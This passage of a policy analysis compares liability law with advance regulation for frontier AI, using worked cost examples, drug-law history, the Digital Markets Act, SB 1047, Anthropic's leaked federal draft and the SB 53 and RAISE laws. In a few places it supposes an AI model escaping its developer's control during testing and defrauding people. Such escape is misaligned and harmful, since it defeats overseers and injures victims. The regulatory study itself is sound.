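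| $10,000 | $86.12 | $70 |
| $20,000 | $87.80 | $81 |

If the danger is as large as companies expect on average, the regulator needs only the low joint standard of $70. If the danger is larger, the regulator should raise the standard, because companies are underestimating their liability. If the danger is smaller, companies are already careful enough and the regulator should leave them alone.

The regulator could instead tell companies what it knows. Shavell assumes that it doesn't, reasoning that some information is too complex or technical to pass on. That is reasonable for thousands of small workshops, but frontier developers employ people who could understand a technical briefing. A regulator might still need a binding standard if the information were secret or the developers didn't believe it.

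### What each method costs to enforce

Shavell's model leaves out the cost of courts and inspectors. His *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation* (2012) uses another example to compare those costs. A restaurant has a 4 per cent chance of a fire that would do $100,000 of harm. Sprinklers cost $2,000 and cut the chance to 1 per cent, which reduces expected harm by $3,000. It costs $500 for either an inspector or a court to check whether a restaurant has sprinklers.

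Inspecting every restaurant costs $500 per restaurant. Under a negligence rule, a court checks for sprinklers only after a fire, also at a cost of $500. A restaurant without sprinklers expects to pay $4,000 in damages, so it installs them, and the chance of a fire falls to 1 per cent. The expected cost of enforcement is therefore 1 per cent of $500, or $5 per restaurant.

A regulator can save money by inspecting at random. If the fine is $100,000, a 2 per cent chance of inspection is just enough to make the restaurant spend $2,000 on sprinklers, and enforcement costs $10 per restaurant. That is still twice the cost under negligence, because the inspector has to visit 2 per cent of restaurants even when all of them comply. Under negligence, a restaurant that skips sprinklers faces a 4 per cent chance that a court will examine it, but since restaurants comply, courts examine only 1 per cent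 of them.

The advantage disappears if the restaurant can't pay. If it has only $10,000, its expected damages without sprinklers are just $400, so it won't buy them. A regulator can still get them installed, but because the largest fine it could collect is $10,000, it would have to inspect 20 per cent of restaurants, at a cost of $100 each. The sprinklers save society $1,000 after their own cost, so inspection is well worth it.

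*Product Safety Regulation and the Law of Torts*, a chapter from the National Academy of Engineering, similarly suggests that courts may be the cheaper way to control very unlikely events. But with advanced AI, some of the least likely events would also cause more damage than any company could pay for. Courts would be cheap in those cases mainly because they would not act until it was too late. Because there are only a few frontier developers, even very thorough inspections would cost little compared with a disaster.

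The difference in cost suggests that regulators can concentrate on a few precautions that matter a great deal and that some companies would otherwise skip, and leave the rest to negligence law. No fire code could list everything a careful restaurant should do. New York City's code has hundreds of requirements, but Shavell notes that it doesn't seem to cover paper decorations hung too close to halogen lamps, which a court can consider if they catch fire.

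Another option is for experts to write standards that courts enforce. Shavell points out that a regulator could publish advice for companies without inspecting them, and courts could use that advice to decide who was negligent. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* likewise suggests that official guidance might affect what courts count as reasonable care. This would use the regulator's expertise at little cost, but it would work only on companies that fear a lawsuit.

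### When nobody knows what a court will require

Negligence works as described only if companies can predict the court's standard. In *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, a working paper that became a well-known 1990 article, Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen (1987) asked what happens if they can't. Taking more care makes an accident less likely or less severe, and it also makes a court less likely to find the company negligent.

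The outcome depends on how uncertain the company is about what a court will require. Suppose each week of testing costs an AI developer $1m and reduces expected harm as in the table below. Three weeks gives the lowest total cost, so that is the ideal. Courts also require three weeks on average, but the developer doesn't know how much its own court will require. In the "small uncertainty" column, the court has a 60 per cent chance of requiring three weeks, a 20 per cent chance of requiring two and a 20 per cent chance of requiring four. In the "large uncertainty" column, the court is equally likely to require no testing or six weeks.

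| Weeks of testing | Expected harm | Total cost to society | Developer's expected cost, small uncertainty | Developer's expected cost, large uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $12.0m | $12.0m | $12.0m | $6.0m |
| 1 | $9.0m | $10.0m | $10.0m | $5.5m |
| 2 | $6.8m | $8.8m | $7.4m | $5.4m |
| 3 | $5.5m | $8.5m | $4.1m | $5.8m |
| 4 | $4.8m | $8.8m | $4.0m | $6.4m |

When uncertainty is small, the developer tests for four weeks, one more than the ideal, because the extra week removes its remaining risk of liability. When uncertainty is large, it tests for only two weeks, because a third would still leave it with an even chance of losing in court, and the six weeks needed to remove that risk would cost too much.

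Kolstad and colleagues give new technologies such as genetic engineering as an example of large uncertainty. Frontier AI is probably another, since courts have had little chance to decide what reasonable testing is. Vague liability may therefore lead companies working on a very new technology to take too little care, rather than too much, as is commonly feared. The common fear may become more accurate as courts settle the law.

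Kolstad and colleagues show that a minimum standard can correct too little care, and that it should usually be set below the ideal level. This matches Shavell's conclusion, but for a different reason. Once a minimum exists, the company assumes that no court will accept less care. It therefore thinks a demanding court is more likely, and takes more care than the minimum requires. If the company was already too careful, the minimum makes things worse.

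The argument assumes that companies change their beliefs in this way. A company that took a two-week minimum to mean the regulator thinks two weeks is enough might stop there, and the regulator would then need to require the full three weeks.

The original proof also had a gap because it assumed that the damages a company expects to pay if it loses equal the average expected harm. But whatever leads a court to demand more care, such as evidence that the product was especially dangerous, could also mean that the harm was larger than average. In a comment with the same title, Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998) completed the proof by also assuming that courts base damages on the harm expected before the accident instead of the actual harm, and that the chance of an accident doesn't depend on whatever shapes the court's view. They call these assumptions mild, although courts normally award damages for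 the actual loss.

### When liability discourages useful activity

Mistakes by courts can also stop companies from pursuing worthwhile activities. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2009) argue in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation* that a clear decision in advance can prevent this. Their argument applies to activities that benefit the public more than they benefit the company, as many medical innovations do.

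The company in the earlier example has a 10 per cent chance of doing $100m of harm, or 2 per cent if it spends $6m on a precaution. Suppose another company has a safer design, with a 2 per cent chance of doing the same harm whether or not it takes the precaution. Courts can see whether a company took the precaution, but they misjudge one design in four. If the risky company skipped the precaution, it would therefore have a 7.5 per cent chance of causing an accident and losing in court. Damages must be at least $80m to make the $6m worth spending.

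Those damages could also deter the safe company. It has a 0.5 per cent chance of causing an accident and then being held liable because the court misjudges its design, so it expects to pay $400,000. If it would earn only $300,000 from the product, it won't launch it. If the product is worth $9m to the public and does $2m of expected harm, society loses $7m as a result.

A regulator could examine the design first and promise the safe company immunity. But regulators make mistakes too, and a risky company that got immunity by mistake would skip the precaution and cause $10m of expected harm. For Schwartzstein and Shleifer, the best policy depends on whether the product would still be worth having without the precaution. If it is worth $11m to the public, it does more good than harm, so full immunity is best. If it is worth $9m, the law should reduce damages for approved companies rather than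 abolish them. If damages were reduced to $60m, the safe company would expect to pay $300,000 and could just afford to launch. A risky company approved by mistake would expect to pay $4.5m, which would drive it out unless it earned at least that much.

Strict liability would be harsher on the safe company. Damages of $75m would be enough to make the risky company buy the precaution, but the safe one would have to pay after every accident, at an expected cost of $1.5m. Negligence therefore has an advantage here, where companies can't collect some of the value of the good they do. Shavell's earlier analysis found that negligence leads to too much activity because companies ignore some of the harm they do.

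The argument depends on companies not receiving the full value of what they produce. Schwartzstein and Shleifer show that if companies did receive it, strict liability with damages equal to the harm would give the ideal result without a regulator. They also assume that the government can't subsidise useful products.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) finds another way liability might backfire. Making the provider of an AI model liable gives it and its business customers a direct reason to spend more on safety, but it also cuts their profits, which limits what they can spend. Which effect is larger depends on the nature of the safety costs. The provider might also pass its liability on by charging customers more for access to the model.

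### Should compliance excuse a company?

Should a company that has met every official standard have to pay if it still does harm? Under a regulatory compliance defence, it does not. A law that protects complying companies in this way is called a safe harbour.

The best argument for the defence is that companies can plan around a rule they can read. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) accepts that OpenAI should probably face liability if one of its models escaped during testing and began defrauding people. But it objects to proposals that would make developers answer for customers' misuse under a standard of care that judges and juries define case by case. A developer can't check beforehand whether it meets a standard that a jury will settle years later. If an expert regulator has already examined the question, it seems wasteful to let a less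 expert jury decide it again.

Schwartzstein and Shleifer think this argument may justify full protection for vaccines and other medicines, where even an imperfect product can do far more good than harm. They do not think it justifies full protection for airlines that follow a regulated maintenance programme, because flights on badly maintained planes are hard to defend. American law has not followed this reasoning. In *Riegel v. Medtronic*, the Supreme Court decided that federal approval protects makers of medical devices from lawsuits, but in *Wyeth v. Levine* it decided that approval does not protect drug makers. Schwartzstein and Shleifer say the rulings differed because of subtle questions of jurisdiction, not efficiency.

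American negligence law generally rejects the defence. Compliance is evidence that a company was careful, but a court can still find that it should have done more. Shavell supports this rule because he thinks regulators leave out most precautions that courts can enforce more cheaply. If the fire code doesn't tell restaurants to remove oily rags from cupboards, that may not mean the regulator decided it was unnecessary. People who want the defence often assume instead that regulators considered every possible precaution and required all the good ones.

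In Shavell's worked example, with $80,000 in assets and a 90 per cent chance of suit, the best standard to use alongside liability is $70, and the average cost is $94.7. If meeting that standard exempted every party from liability, they would all spend exactly $70, including those that could do $100,000 of harm, and the average cost would rise to about $120. Without liability, the regulator would have to raise the standard to $86.12 to bring the average cost down to $96.1. A legislature that gives companies immunity for meeting a low minimum standard is therefore combining two policies that work badly together.

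D'Antoni and Tabbach (2019), in *The Complementary Role of Liability and Safety Regulation*, reach a similar conclusion in a different way. They study accidents that money can't fully compensate, such as fatal ones, where potential victims can also affect their own exposure. In their model, a safety rule can help courts demand more care, and the rule should be less strict than the court's standard. If meeting the rule were a complete defence, the court's higher standard would have no effect.

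The defence would also make weak rules more valuable to companies. A company that persuades a regulator to require too little testing saves the cost of the tests but may have to pay later for the harm. The defence would remove that liability, so an industry would have even more reason to spend money on lobbying.

A compromise is to excuse a company only on questions that the regulator actually decided. Geistfeld (2014), in *Tort Law in the Age of Statutes*, argues that several American doctrines already share the principle that a regulation should affect a victim's claim only if it reflects a policy decision that bears on that claim. These doctrines include the rule that breaching a safety regulation is negligence in itself, the compliance defence, and preemption, which lets federal law displace claims under state law. A restaurant would then have a good defence for lacking sprinklers if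 officials had studied them for small kitchens and decided that they weren't worth the money, but it would have no such defence for the oily rags, which nobody had considered.

For a frontier developer, that would protect only a specific decision, not the company's conduct in general. Suppose a regulator reviewed a model's ability to help with cyberattacks and concluded that the developer's safeguards were enough. A court might defer to that conclusion if criminals later used the model in the way the regulator had studied. It would have no reason to defer if the model gave dangerous medical advice, which the regulator had never examined. The developer should also lose its protection if it withheld test results, as Boeing withheld information about the 737 MAX, because the regulator would then have approved a different product from the one sold.

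## Decide whether to act before the first disaster or wait for evidence

All of these comparisons assume that legislators have some idea how large the risk is. With a new technology they may not, and they must then choose between writing a rule on thin evidence and waiting for better evidence. If they wait, they may be able to write a narrower rule or find that they need none. But people may suffer irreversible harm in the meantime, and the industry may be hard to change by the time the evidence is clear.

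The second danger is half of a problem that the British academic David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A government can change the course of a new technology cheaply but can't foresee its effects. By the time the effects are visible, companies have built factories and customers depend on the product, so change is slow and expensive. A city could have restricted cars with little disruption in 1910, but few people could have predicted smog then. By 1960, many residents had bought houses that they could reach only by car.

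### When waiting is most dangerous

In *Mapping AI Policy*, Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) suggest looking at whether people can reverse the harm, how fast it arrives and who bears the loss. Prevention is worth more when a harm is permanent, such as a death or an election that a fake video has swung, or when it happens too fast for anyone to respond, as an attack on a power grid might. A lender's biased AI model does its damage slowly, so a regulator has more time to notice and correct it.

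Developers are the first to pay for a rule, and they usually pass the cost on to their customers. If regulators wait, the first losses fall on victims, who then have to seek compensation through courts that may be slow and expensive. Suppose a test costs $2m and the developer has a million customers, so each pays $2. If the developer skips the test and one family loses its savings to a fraud, that family bears the whole loss until a court orders compensation, and it may not be able to afford a lawyer.

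The criteria can conflict. The biased lending model does its harm slowly, which favours waiting, but it harms people who are badly placed to sue, which favours a rule. Curl and Rozenshtein also point out that prevention requires the government to predict the harm, and that rules for a technology with as many uses as AI can easily cover too much. Responding later lets society learn from what goes wrong, but the lessons do little for the people already harmed.

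### What two years of waiting could cost

Suppose a safety rule would cost an industry $2m a year, and two years of research will show whether the risk it addresses is real. The risk has a 10 per cent chance of being real. If it is, each year without the rule carries a 5 per cent chance of a $1bn disaster, which the rule would eliminate.

If the risk is real, the chance of a disaster within two years is 9.75 per cent (1 − 0.95²). The expected cost of waiting is therefore 10 per cent × 9.75 per cent × $1bn, or $9.75m. Acting now costs $4m for two years of the rule. After that, the government has the rule only if the risk is real, whichever policy it chose, so the two policies cost the same from then on.

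But governments often keep rules that they no longer need. If a needless rule stayed in force for another eight years, it would waste $16m. There is a 90 per cent chance that the rule is needless, so this raises the expected cost of acting by $14.4m to $18.4m, almost twice the cost of waiting.

A cheaper rule, such as a duty to report test results and accidents, might speed up the research. Suppose it costs $0.5m a year and settles the question in one year instead of two. The public is then exposed for one year, at an expected cost of $5m. Adding the cost of the reports and the expected cost of the full rule, which has a 10 per cent chance of being needed in the second year, brings the total to $5.7m.

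| Policy | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Adopt the rule now and drop it after two years if it is needless | $4m |
| Require reports for one year, then adopt the rule if the risk is real | $5.7m |
| Wait two years, then adopt the rule if the risk is real | $9.75m |
| Adopt the rule now and keep it for eight more years even if it is needless | $18.4m |

Whether acting is cheaper than waiting depends on how likely the risk is to be real. If the government can drop a needless rule after two years, acting is cheaper when the chance that the risk is real is above about 4 per cent. If the rule would stay for another eight years, the chance has to be above about 18 per cent. Two legislators who both put the chance at 10 per cent could therefore disagree about the rule, because only one of them expects it to be dropped if it proves needless.

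A legislature that is slow to repeal rules may also be slow to pass them. If it needed three years to act after the research was finished, the public would be exposed for five years, and the expected loss from waiting would rise to $22.6m. Acting now would cost $19m over the same period, even including the eight needless years. This illustrates Collingridge's point that waiting keeps losses low only if the government can still act quickly afterward.

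The example also assumes that the research gives a clear answer, which the absence of disasters alone would not. Two years without a disaster would be likely even if the risk were real, so they should lower a 10 per cent estimate that it is real only to about 9.1 per cent. Ten such years would lower it to about 6.2 per cent. A government that waits for evidence without funding research or requiring companies to report what they find will learn very little until a disaster happens.

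### Expiry dates and scheduled reviews

The difference between $4m and $18.4m comes entirely from what happens to the rule if it turns out to be unnecessary. An expiry clause, or sunset clause, ends a rule on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it. Supporters then have to win a second vote to keep the rule, rather than opponents having to win a vote to repeal it.

The danger of an expiry date is that a deadlocked legislature may let a good rule lapse. In the example, there is a 90 per cent chance that the rule is needless and wastes $2m a year, so an expiry date saves up to $1.8m a year on average. There is a 10 per cent chance that the risk is real, in which case losing the rule costs a net $48m a year ($50m of expected harm minus the $2m cost of the rule). The expiry date therefore pays for itself only if the legislature would fail to renew a needed rule less than 37.5 per cent of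 the time. For a disaster ten times as large, the limit falls below 4 per cent.

An expiry date therefore suits rules against moderate harms, but a scheduled review is safer for rules against a possible catastrophe, because the rule stays in force while officials decide whether to change it. The review needs a date, a named body to carry it out, and a way to turn its findings into changes to the rule.

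### American drug law changed after two disasters

Before 1938, American companies could sell a new medicine without testing whether it was safe. In the autumn of 1937, the S. E. Massengill Company sold a liquid version of an antibacterial drug, sulfanilamide, dissolved in diethylene glycol, a poison related to antifreeze. Nobody at the company had tested the mixture on animals, and it killed more than 100 people, many of them children. The Food and Drug Administration could seize the stock only because the company had called it an "elixir", which falsely implied that it contained alcohol. Massengill paid a fine of about $26,000 for the misleading name.

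Congress had been debating a new drug law since 1933 and passed one in June 1938. Manufacturers had to send the agency evidence that a drug was safe before selling it, and could go ahead if the agency did not object within 60 days. The original 1933 bill had no such requirement, and its supporters added one after the deaths, so an earlier law might have missed the danger. Congress learned what to require by waiting, but a test on a few laboratory animals could have prevented the deaths.

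The 1938 law helped keep thalidomide off the American market. A German company began selling the sedative in 1957, and it caused severe malformations in about 10,000 children worldwide whose mothers had taken it in early pregnancy. An American company applied to sell it in the United States in 1960. Frances Kelsey, the reviewer in charge, kept asking for more evidence, which restarted the 60-day review period each time, until the German maker withdrew the drug in November 1961. The United States had 17 known cases, some from samples the American company had given doctors for trials.

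In October 1962, after the thalidomide disaster, Congress strengthened the drug law. Manufacturers now had to prove that a new drug was effective as well as safe, and they couldn't sell it until the Food and Drug Administration approved it. Requiring proof of effectiveness was an odd response to thalidomide, because the problem with that drug was its danger. But Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the drug industry since 1959, mainly over prices, and the disaster gave his stalled bill the votes it needed. Legislators who wait for a disaster may end up passing whichever bill is ready.

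In 1973, the economist Sam Peltzman published the best-known criticism of the 1962 law. Companies introduced about 40 new drugs a year in the decade before the law, but about 16 a year afterwards. Peltzman found little sign that the drugs that reached the market after the law were better, and estimated that it cost patients as much as a tax of 5 to 10 per cent on their medicines. Deaths caused by delaying a good drug are much harder to count than deaths caused by a bad one, so a regulator has more reason to fear approving a bad drug than delaying a good one.

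Critics replied that the number of new drugs had begun to fall before 1962, and that it fell in other countries too. A 1978 study by Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas found that new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States during the 1960s, but also about threefold in Britain. That leaves American regulation to account for a roughly twofold fall, which is still a large loss. The benefits may also have been larger than Peltzman thought. In its review of the medicines it had approved between 1938 and 1962, the agency had judged 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective by 1984. Patients had been paying for those drugs, and some had presumably gone without a treatment that worked.

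Congress did not seriously address the delays until 1992, 30 years after the law that Peltzman criticised. That year it let the agency charge manufacturers fees and hire more reviewers, and approval times roughly halved over the decade. Congress and the industry have to renegotiate the agency's deadlines every five years, when the fee law expires. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the regulatory process still typically takes seven to eight years, and he fears that it will delay treatments that AI helps to discover. He nonetheless favours strict safety tests for AI itself.

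### Google Shopping and the Digital Markets Act

European competition law mostly works after the fact. The European Commission investigates a company suspected of abusing its power over a market, and fines it if the abuse is proven. In 2009 Foundem, a small British price-comparison site, complained that Google was pushing rivals down its search results and placing its own shopping service at the top. The Commission opened an investigation in November 2010, negotiated for several years over remedies that Google offered, and fined the company €2.42bn in June 2017. Google's last appeal failed in September 2024, almost 15 years after the complaint and about eight years after Foundem closed.

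The European Union responded by adopting the Digital Markets Act in 2022. The act lists what the largest platforms, which it calls gatekeepers, must and must not do. For example, a gatekeeper may not favor its own services over a rival's in rankings. The Commission no longer has to prove in each case that the conduct damaged competition. In September 2023 it named six gatekeepers (Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, ByteDance, Meta and Microsoft), which had to comply by March 2024.

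Enforcement has been faster. The Commission opened its first investigations in March 2024, and in April 2025 it fined Apple €500m for stopping app developers from steering customers to cheaper offers elsewhere. It fined Meta €200m for making users either accept tracking or pay. Those cases took 13 months, compared with 79 for Google Shopping, although Apple and Meta both appealed. Meta then agreed to offer Europeans a version with less personalised advertising from January 2026. Apple had to let rival app stores onto European iPhones and offer users a choice of browsers. The maker of Aloha, a small browser, told Reuters that its number of European users rose by 250 per cent in March 2024.

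The act has had less success with the original conduct, Google's favouring of its own services in search. In March 2025, almost eight years after the fine, the Commission reached the preliminary view that Google was still doing this. In January 2026 it opened proceedings to specify how Google should share search data with competitors. Under a prohibition, the regulator does not have to prove harm, but it still has to check whether a complicated product complies.

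Apple called for the act's repeal in September 2025 and said the rules had made it delay features in Europe. Google said its changes to search had cut hotels' free clicks by as much as 30 per cent, because more traffic went to booking sites. Both companies have an interest in the outcome, but hotels and iPhone owners are among those the act was supposed to help.

Yoo (2024), in *Conceptual Frameworks to Guide When to Replace Competition Law with Rules*, makes a more general criticism. American courts ban a business practice outright only after they have seen enough cases to be confident that it is nearly always harmful. Otherwise, they weigh the circumstances of each case. Yoo would apply the same test to regulation and argues that the act fails it, because economic research finds that most of the practices it covers are usually neutral or good for consumers. In Yoo's view, Europe should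 have learned from more cases before setting rules.

Defenders of the act can reply that the Commission did wait for evidence, and based several of the prohibitions on its own earlier cases against the same companies. Yoo also accepts that agencies are better than courts at remedies that need constant supervision, and cites an American railway price dispute that reached the Supreme Court three times. Google's search results seem to need that kind of supervision. It is too early to say whether the act has made Europeans better off, since fines and browser downloads measure activity rather than prices or quality. The act required the Commission to review it by May 2026 and every three years after that, which at least gives critics a regular chance to ask for changes.

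### California's SB 1047

California's legislators faced the same choice over AI in 2024. Senator Scott Wiener's bill, SB 1047, covered models that cost more than $100m to train. It aimed to prevent "critical harms" such as cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction (Gluck, 2024, *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*). The state Senate passed it 32 to 1 in May (LegiScan, *CA SB1047*). The bill would have required developers to write a safety plan, test their models thoroughly enough to give "reasonable assurance" against a catastrophe, and consider guidance from a new state agency. The state could have sued for large penalties even if nobody had been hurt.

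In a letter of 23 July, Anthropic (2024) said it would support the bill only if legislators moved it from "pre-harm enforcement" to deterrence, by holding companies responsible for "actual catastrophes". It wanted large developers to publish a safety plan without the state deciding what the plan should contain. Before any harm, the state could act only if a company had no plan, failed to follow it or lied about it, or if a catastrophe was imminent. After a disaster with mass casualties or more than $500m of damage, a court would consider the quality of the plan when deciding whether the developer had taken reasonable care.

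The main reason was that nobody yet knew what worked. Anthropic's leaders had spent months drafting the company's own safety policy, and still found many ambiguities the first time they applied it to a product. Anthropic thought that a new agency with no experience of building models could easily impose the wrong requirements and leave companies stuck with them. It also said that deterrence should appeal to honest sceptics, who could choose not to guard against risks they did not believe in but would face the consequences if they were wrong.

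This has the same weakness as Weil's argument for liability, because developers who doubt the risk would decide whether to guard against it. Anthropic was worth about $18bn in early 2024, so it could have paid for a $500m disaster but not for the larger ones it also had in mind in its letter. Courts had never applied a standard of reasonable care to AI, so the standard might also have been too uncertain to produce enough testing, as Kolstad and colleagues found for new technologies in general. But Anthropic also asked for a duty to publish a plan and be honest about it, which would have applied from the start and given outsiders some information about the risk.

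Legislators accepted much of this in August. They dropped the new agency and, according to MultiState's *California Committee Advances Major AI Legislation But with Changes*, limited the attorney general's civil actions to cases of actual harm or imminent danger. They also replaced a criminal penalty for lying to the government with a civil one (Fortune, 2024). The bill still required outside audits, and the attorney general could still ask a court to order a company to comply before any harm occurred.

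On 21 August Anthropic (2024) told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill was now about halfway between the original and what it had asked for, and that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. Anthropic also forecast that serious misuse of AI might be possible in one to three years, and that detailed rules might make sense in as little as two to three, once the industry knew which practices worked. House Science Committee Democrats (2024) were less satisfied with the changes, writing that there were "still substantial problems" with how the bill was constructed.

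Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller models might be just as dangerous (Crouse, 2024, *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill*). He also objected that it didn't take into account whether anyone was using a model in a high-risk setting (SiliconANGLE, 2024, *California Gov. Gavin Newsom shoots down divisive AI safety bill SB 1047*). The second objection would be a good one against a law about biased lending, but it is weaker against a law about bioweapons, because a model that can help make one is dangerous whether or not its other customers use it in high-risk settings.

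### What the wait taught, and what it cost

California passed a narrower law on transparency, SB 53, a year later. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds the same pattern in other states, where the strictest bills failed and those closer to existing industry practice became law. Amodei defends this order of events. In 2023 and 2024 Anthropic could see that AI might help someone make a biological weapon, but it didn't know what form the danger would take or how to test for it. Amodei says that when the company wrote itself a rigid list of safety requirements, the ones that hardly mattered could take up 95 per cent of the work, and the list left out some of the biggest risks. A company can correct such a list in weeks, which is faster than a legislature can amend a law.

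By June 2026, Amodei thought there was enough evidence, and he called for binding rules like those for aircraft, with compulsory testing by outsiders and a power to block unsafe models. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, had shown that AI could find and exploit weaknesses in important computer systems. This was 22 months after the letter to Newsom, within the range forecast there. Anthropic's two positions are therefore consistent, and the transparency laws resemble the cheap reporting rule in the example.

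No catastrophe happened during the two-year wait, but that is weak evidence that waiting was safe. Waiting also made AI companies harder to regulate, which is the problem Collingridge described. Anthropic's value rose more than fortyfold between early 2024 and May 2026, and a company of that size has far more money for lobbying and far more customers who would object if the government withdrew its product. Amodei worries that AI companies could become powerful enough to capture the state.

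### Anthropic's draft bill of October 2026

Anthropic's draft federal bill, which leaked in October 2026, would turn this change of mind into law. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that the draft would allow a model to be blocked only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1bn of damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Outside evaluators would check the models and report any imminent risk within 72 hours. The Commerce Department would then have to persuade a federal court to block the model, and no other agency could suspend one.

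Anthropic had a recent reason to want a judge involved. In June the government barred foreigners from using Anthropic's two newest models, citing a way around their safeguards. According to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic blocks most advanced AI models after US bars foreign use* (2026), the company said it could comply only by suspending them for everybody. In the same month, Anthropic (2026) published a policy framework that listed court enforcement among several ways to stop officials from abusing a power to block models. According to TechSpot, a company spokesperson told reporters that the draft represented the framework's proposals. The thresholds can also be defended on practical grounds, because they match those in California's laws and keep the government from banning a model over minor harms that ordinary lawsuits can deal with.

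Critics thought the draft would make a dangerous model harder to stop. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, points out that the court would decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluators. The court would have to consider how a ban would harm the developer, its users and the public, but Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode notes that the draft did not tell it to consider the harm from leaving the model on the market. Evaluators could certify themselves, and Charlie Bullock of LawAI expects them to compete by offering the cheapest and least demanding audits. Hashim also quotes Zvi Mowshowitz, who thinks Anthropic is more afraid that the government will enforce rules against Anthropic than that it will be unable to enforce them against everyone.

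The word "imminent" may matter more than the figures of 50 people and $1bn. In the worked example, the risk has a 10 per cent chance of being real and, if it is, a 5 per cent chance of striking in any year, so the chance of a $1bn disaster is 0.5 per cent a year. A rule costing $2m is worth having against such a risk, but a judge would be unlikely to call the risk imminent. The draft's testing duties would still apply to the model, but if the tests were inconclusive, the government would have to let the company release it. That may be right for one product with a small risk, but it is harder to defend if several developers release several such models every year.

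The draft would also have made the law hard to update. The June framework recommended that an agency review at least once a year which developers the law covers, and that Congress override state laws only if it passed a rigorous federal one. Hashim reports that the draft would override the main state laws on frontier AI but never let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. Any improvement would need another act of Congress. Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on AI auditing, argues that a law that overrides state rules should at least create a federal system that can evolve.

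After several days of criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. The June framework already had a better answer to the problem of imminence. It suggested letting the government restrict a model at once if a catastrophe seemed imminent, with the restriction lapsing after a set period unless a court upheld it. Legislators could allow similar temporary orders on weaker evidence, lasting long enough to finish the tests. If an official acted arbitrarily, the developer would lose a few weeks of sales, and the government could protect the public without waiting for a trial to end.

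## Choose the form of the advance rule: what AI laws and bills require

A government that wants to act before a disaster can require anything from a published document to a licence for each AI model. Most requirements in AI laws and bills take one of six forms, which the table lists from least to most constraining.

| Form | Who must prove what | What a breach costs | How it typically fails |
|---|---|---|---|
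| Disclosure | The state must prove that the developer published nothing, or something false | A fine | The developer publishes vague promises |
| Incident reporting | The state must prove that the developer knew of an incident and kept quiet | A fine | The definition leaves out serious incidents, or the developer doesn't look for them |
| Independent audit | The developer must satisfy an outside auditor | A critical report, or a fine for refusing the audit | The auditor wants to keep its client |
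| Duty of care | The state must prove that the developer was careless | A fine or a court order, even without harm | Nobody knows what counts as careful |
| Binding standard | The state must prove that the developer missed a stated requirement | A fine or a court order | The standard goes out of date |
| Licence | The developer must prove that its model is safe enough | The developer can't sell the model | Officials take too long, or approve what they can't check |

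If the evidence is unclear, the developer loses under a licence but wins under most of the other forms, because those require somebody else to prove a breach.

In early December 2026, American law on frontier models consisted mainly of two state laws on disclosure and incident reporting. European law went further, while stricter measures in the United States were only proposals or promises.

| Measure | Status | Strongest form it contains |
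|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Law, in force since January 2026 | Incident reporting |
| New York's RAISE Act | Law, takes effect in January 2027 | Incident reporting |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Law, in force since August 2025 | Duty to assess and reduce serious risks |
| FRONTIER Act | Proposed (House bill) | Independent audit, with emergency orders |
| Senate duty-of-care draft | Proposed (discussion draft) | Duty of care |
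| SAFE AI Act | Proposed (outline) | Binding requirements, with evaluators inside companies |
| MONITOR Act | Proposed (Senate) | Licence |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Independent audit |

### Disclosure in California and New York

SB 53's main duties are in the California Legislature's *California § 22757.12* (2025). A large frontier developer, one with more than $500m in revenue the year before, must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes how it decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, reduces that risk, and protects the model from theft. The framework must also cover models the company uses only internally. With each new model, the company must publish a summary of its risk assessments and of how far outsiders took part in them. It may not make materially false statements about these matters, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

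California lets each developer decide what to put in its framework. Suppose one company promises to test every model for four weeks and another promises to test "as appropriate". If both test for one week, the first has broken the law and the second probably hasn't. The law therefore gives cautious companies a reason to promise less.

The maximum penalty is $1m per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025). A developer that promised the $6m precaution from the earlier example and then skipped it would save $6m and risk a $1m fine. The fine can make a company publish a document, which costs little, but it is too small to motivate expensive precautions.

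Disclosure has to work mainly through the people who read it. A hospital can refuse to buy from a developer with a weak framework, and a court hearing a negligence case can compare what the company did with what it promised. Johnson's study of press releases about unsafe workplaces suggests that publicity works where such readers have some power. The EU AI Act instead has developers give similar information directly to regulators, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). Regulators can then see details that would help criminals or competitors if published, but customers have to trust the regulators to act on them. California uses both methods. Developers publish their assessments of models they release and, usually every three months, send the state a confidential summary of the risks from models they use internally.

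Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended version, which she signed in March 2026, follows California's law closely. It also lets the state's financial regulator write further rules, so New York could later require more than California does without passing another law.

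Both states dropped stronger provisions on the way:

- New York's original bill barred developers from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amended law has no such ban.
- New York cut its maximum fines from $10m to $1m for a first violation and from $30m to $3m for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*.
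- MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that New York also left out the outside audits and whistleblower protections of earlier drafts.
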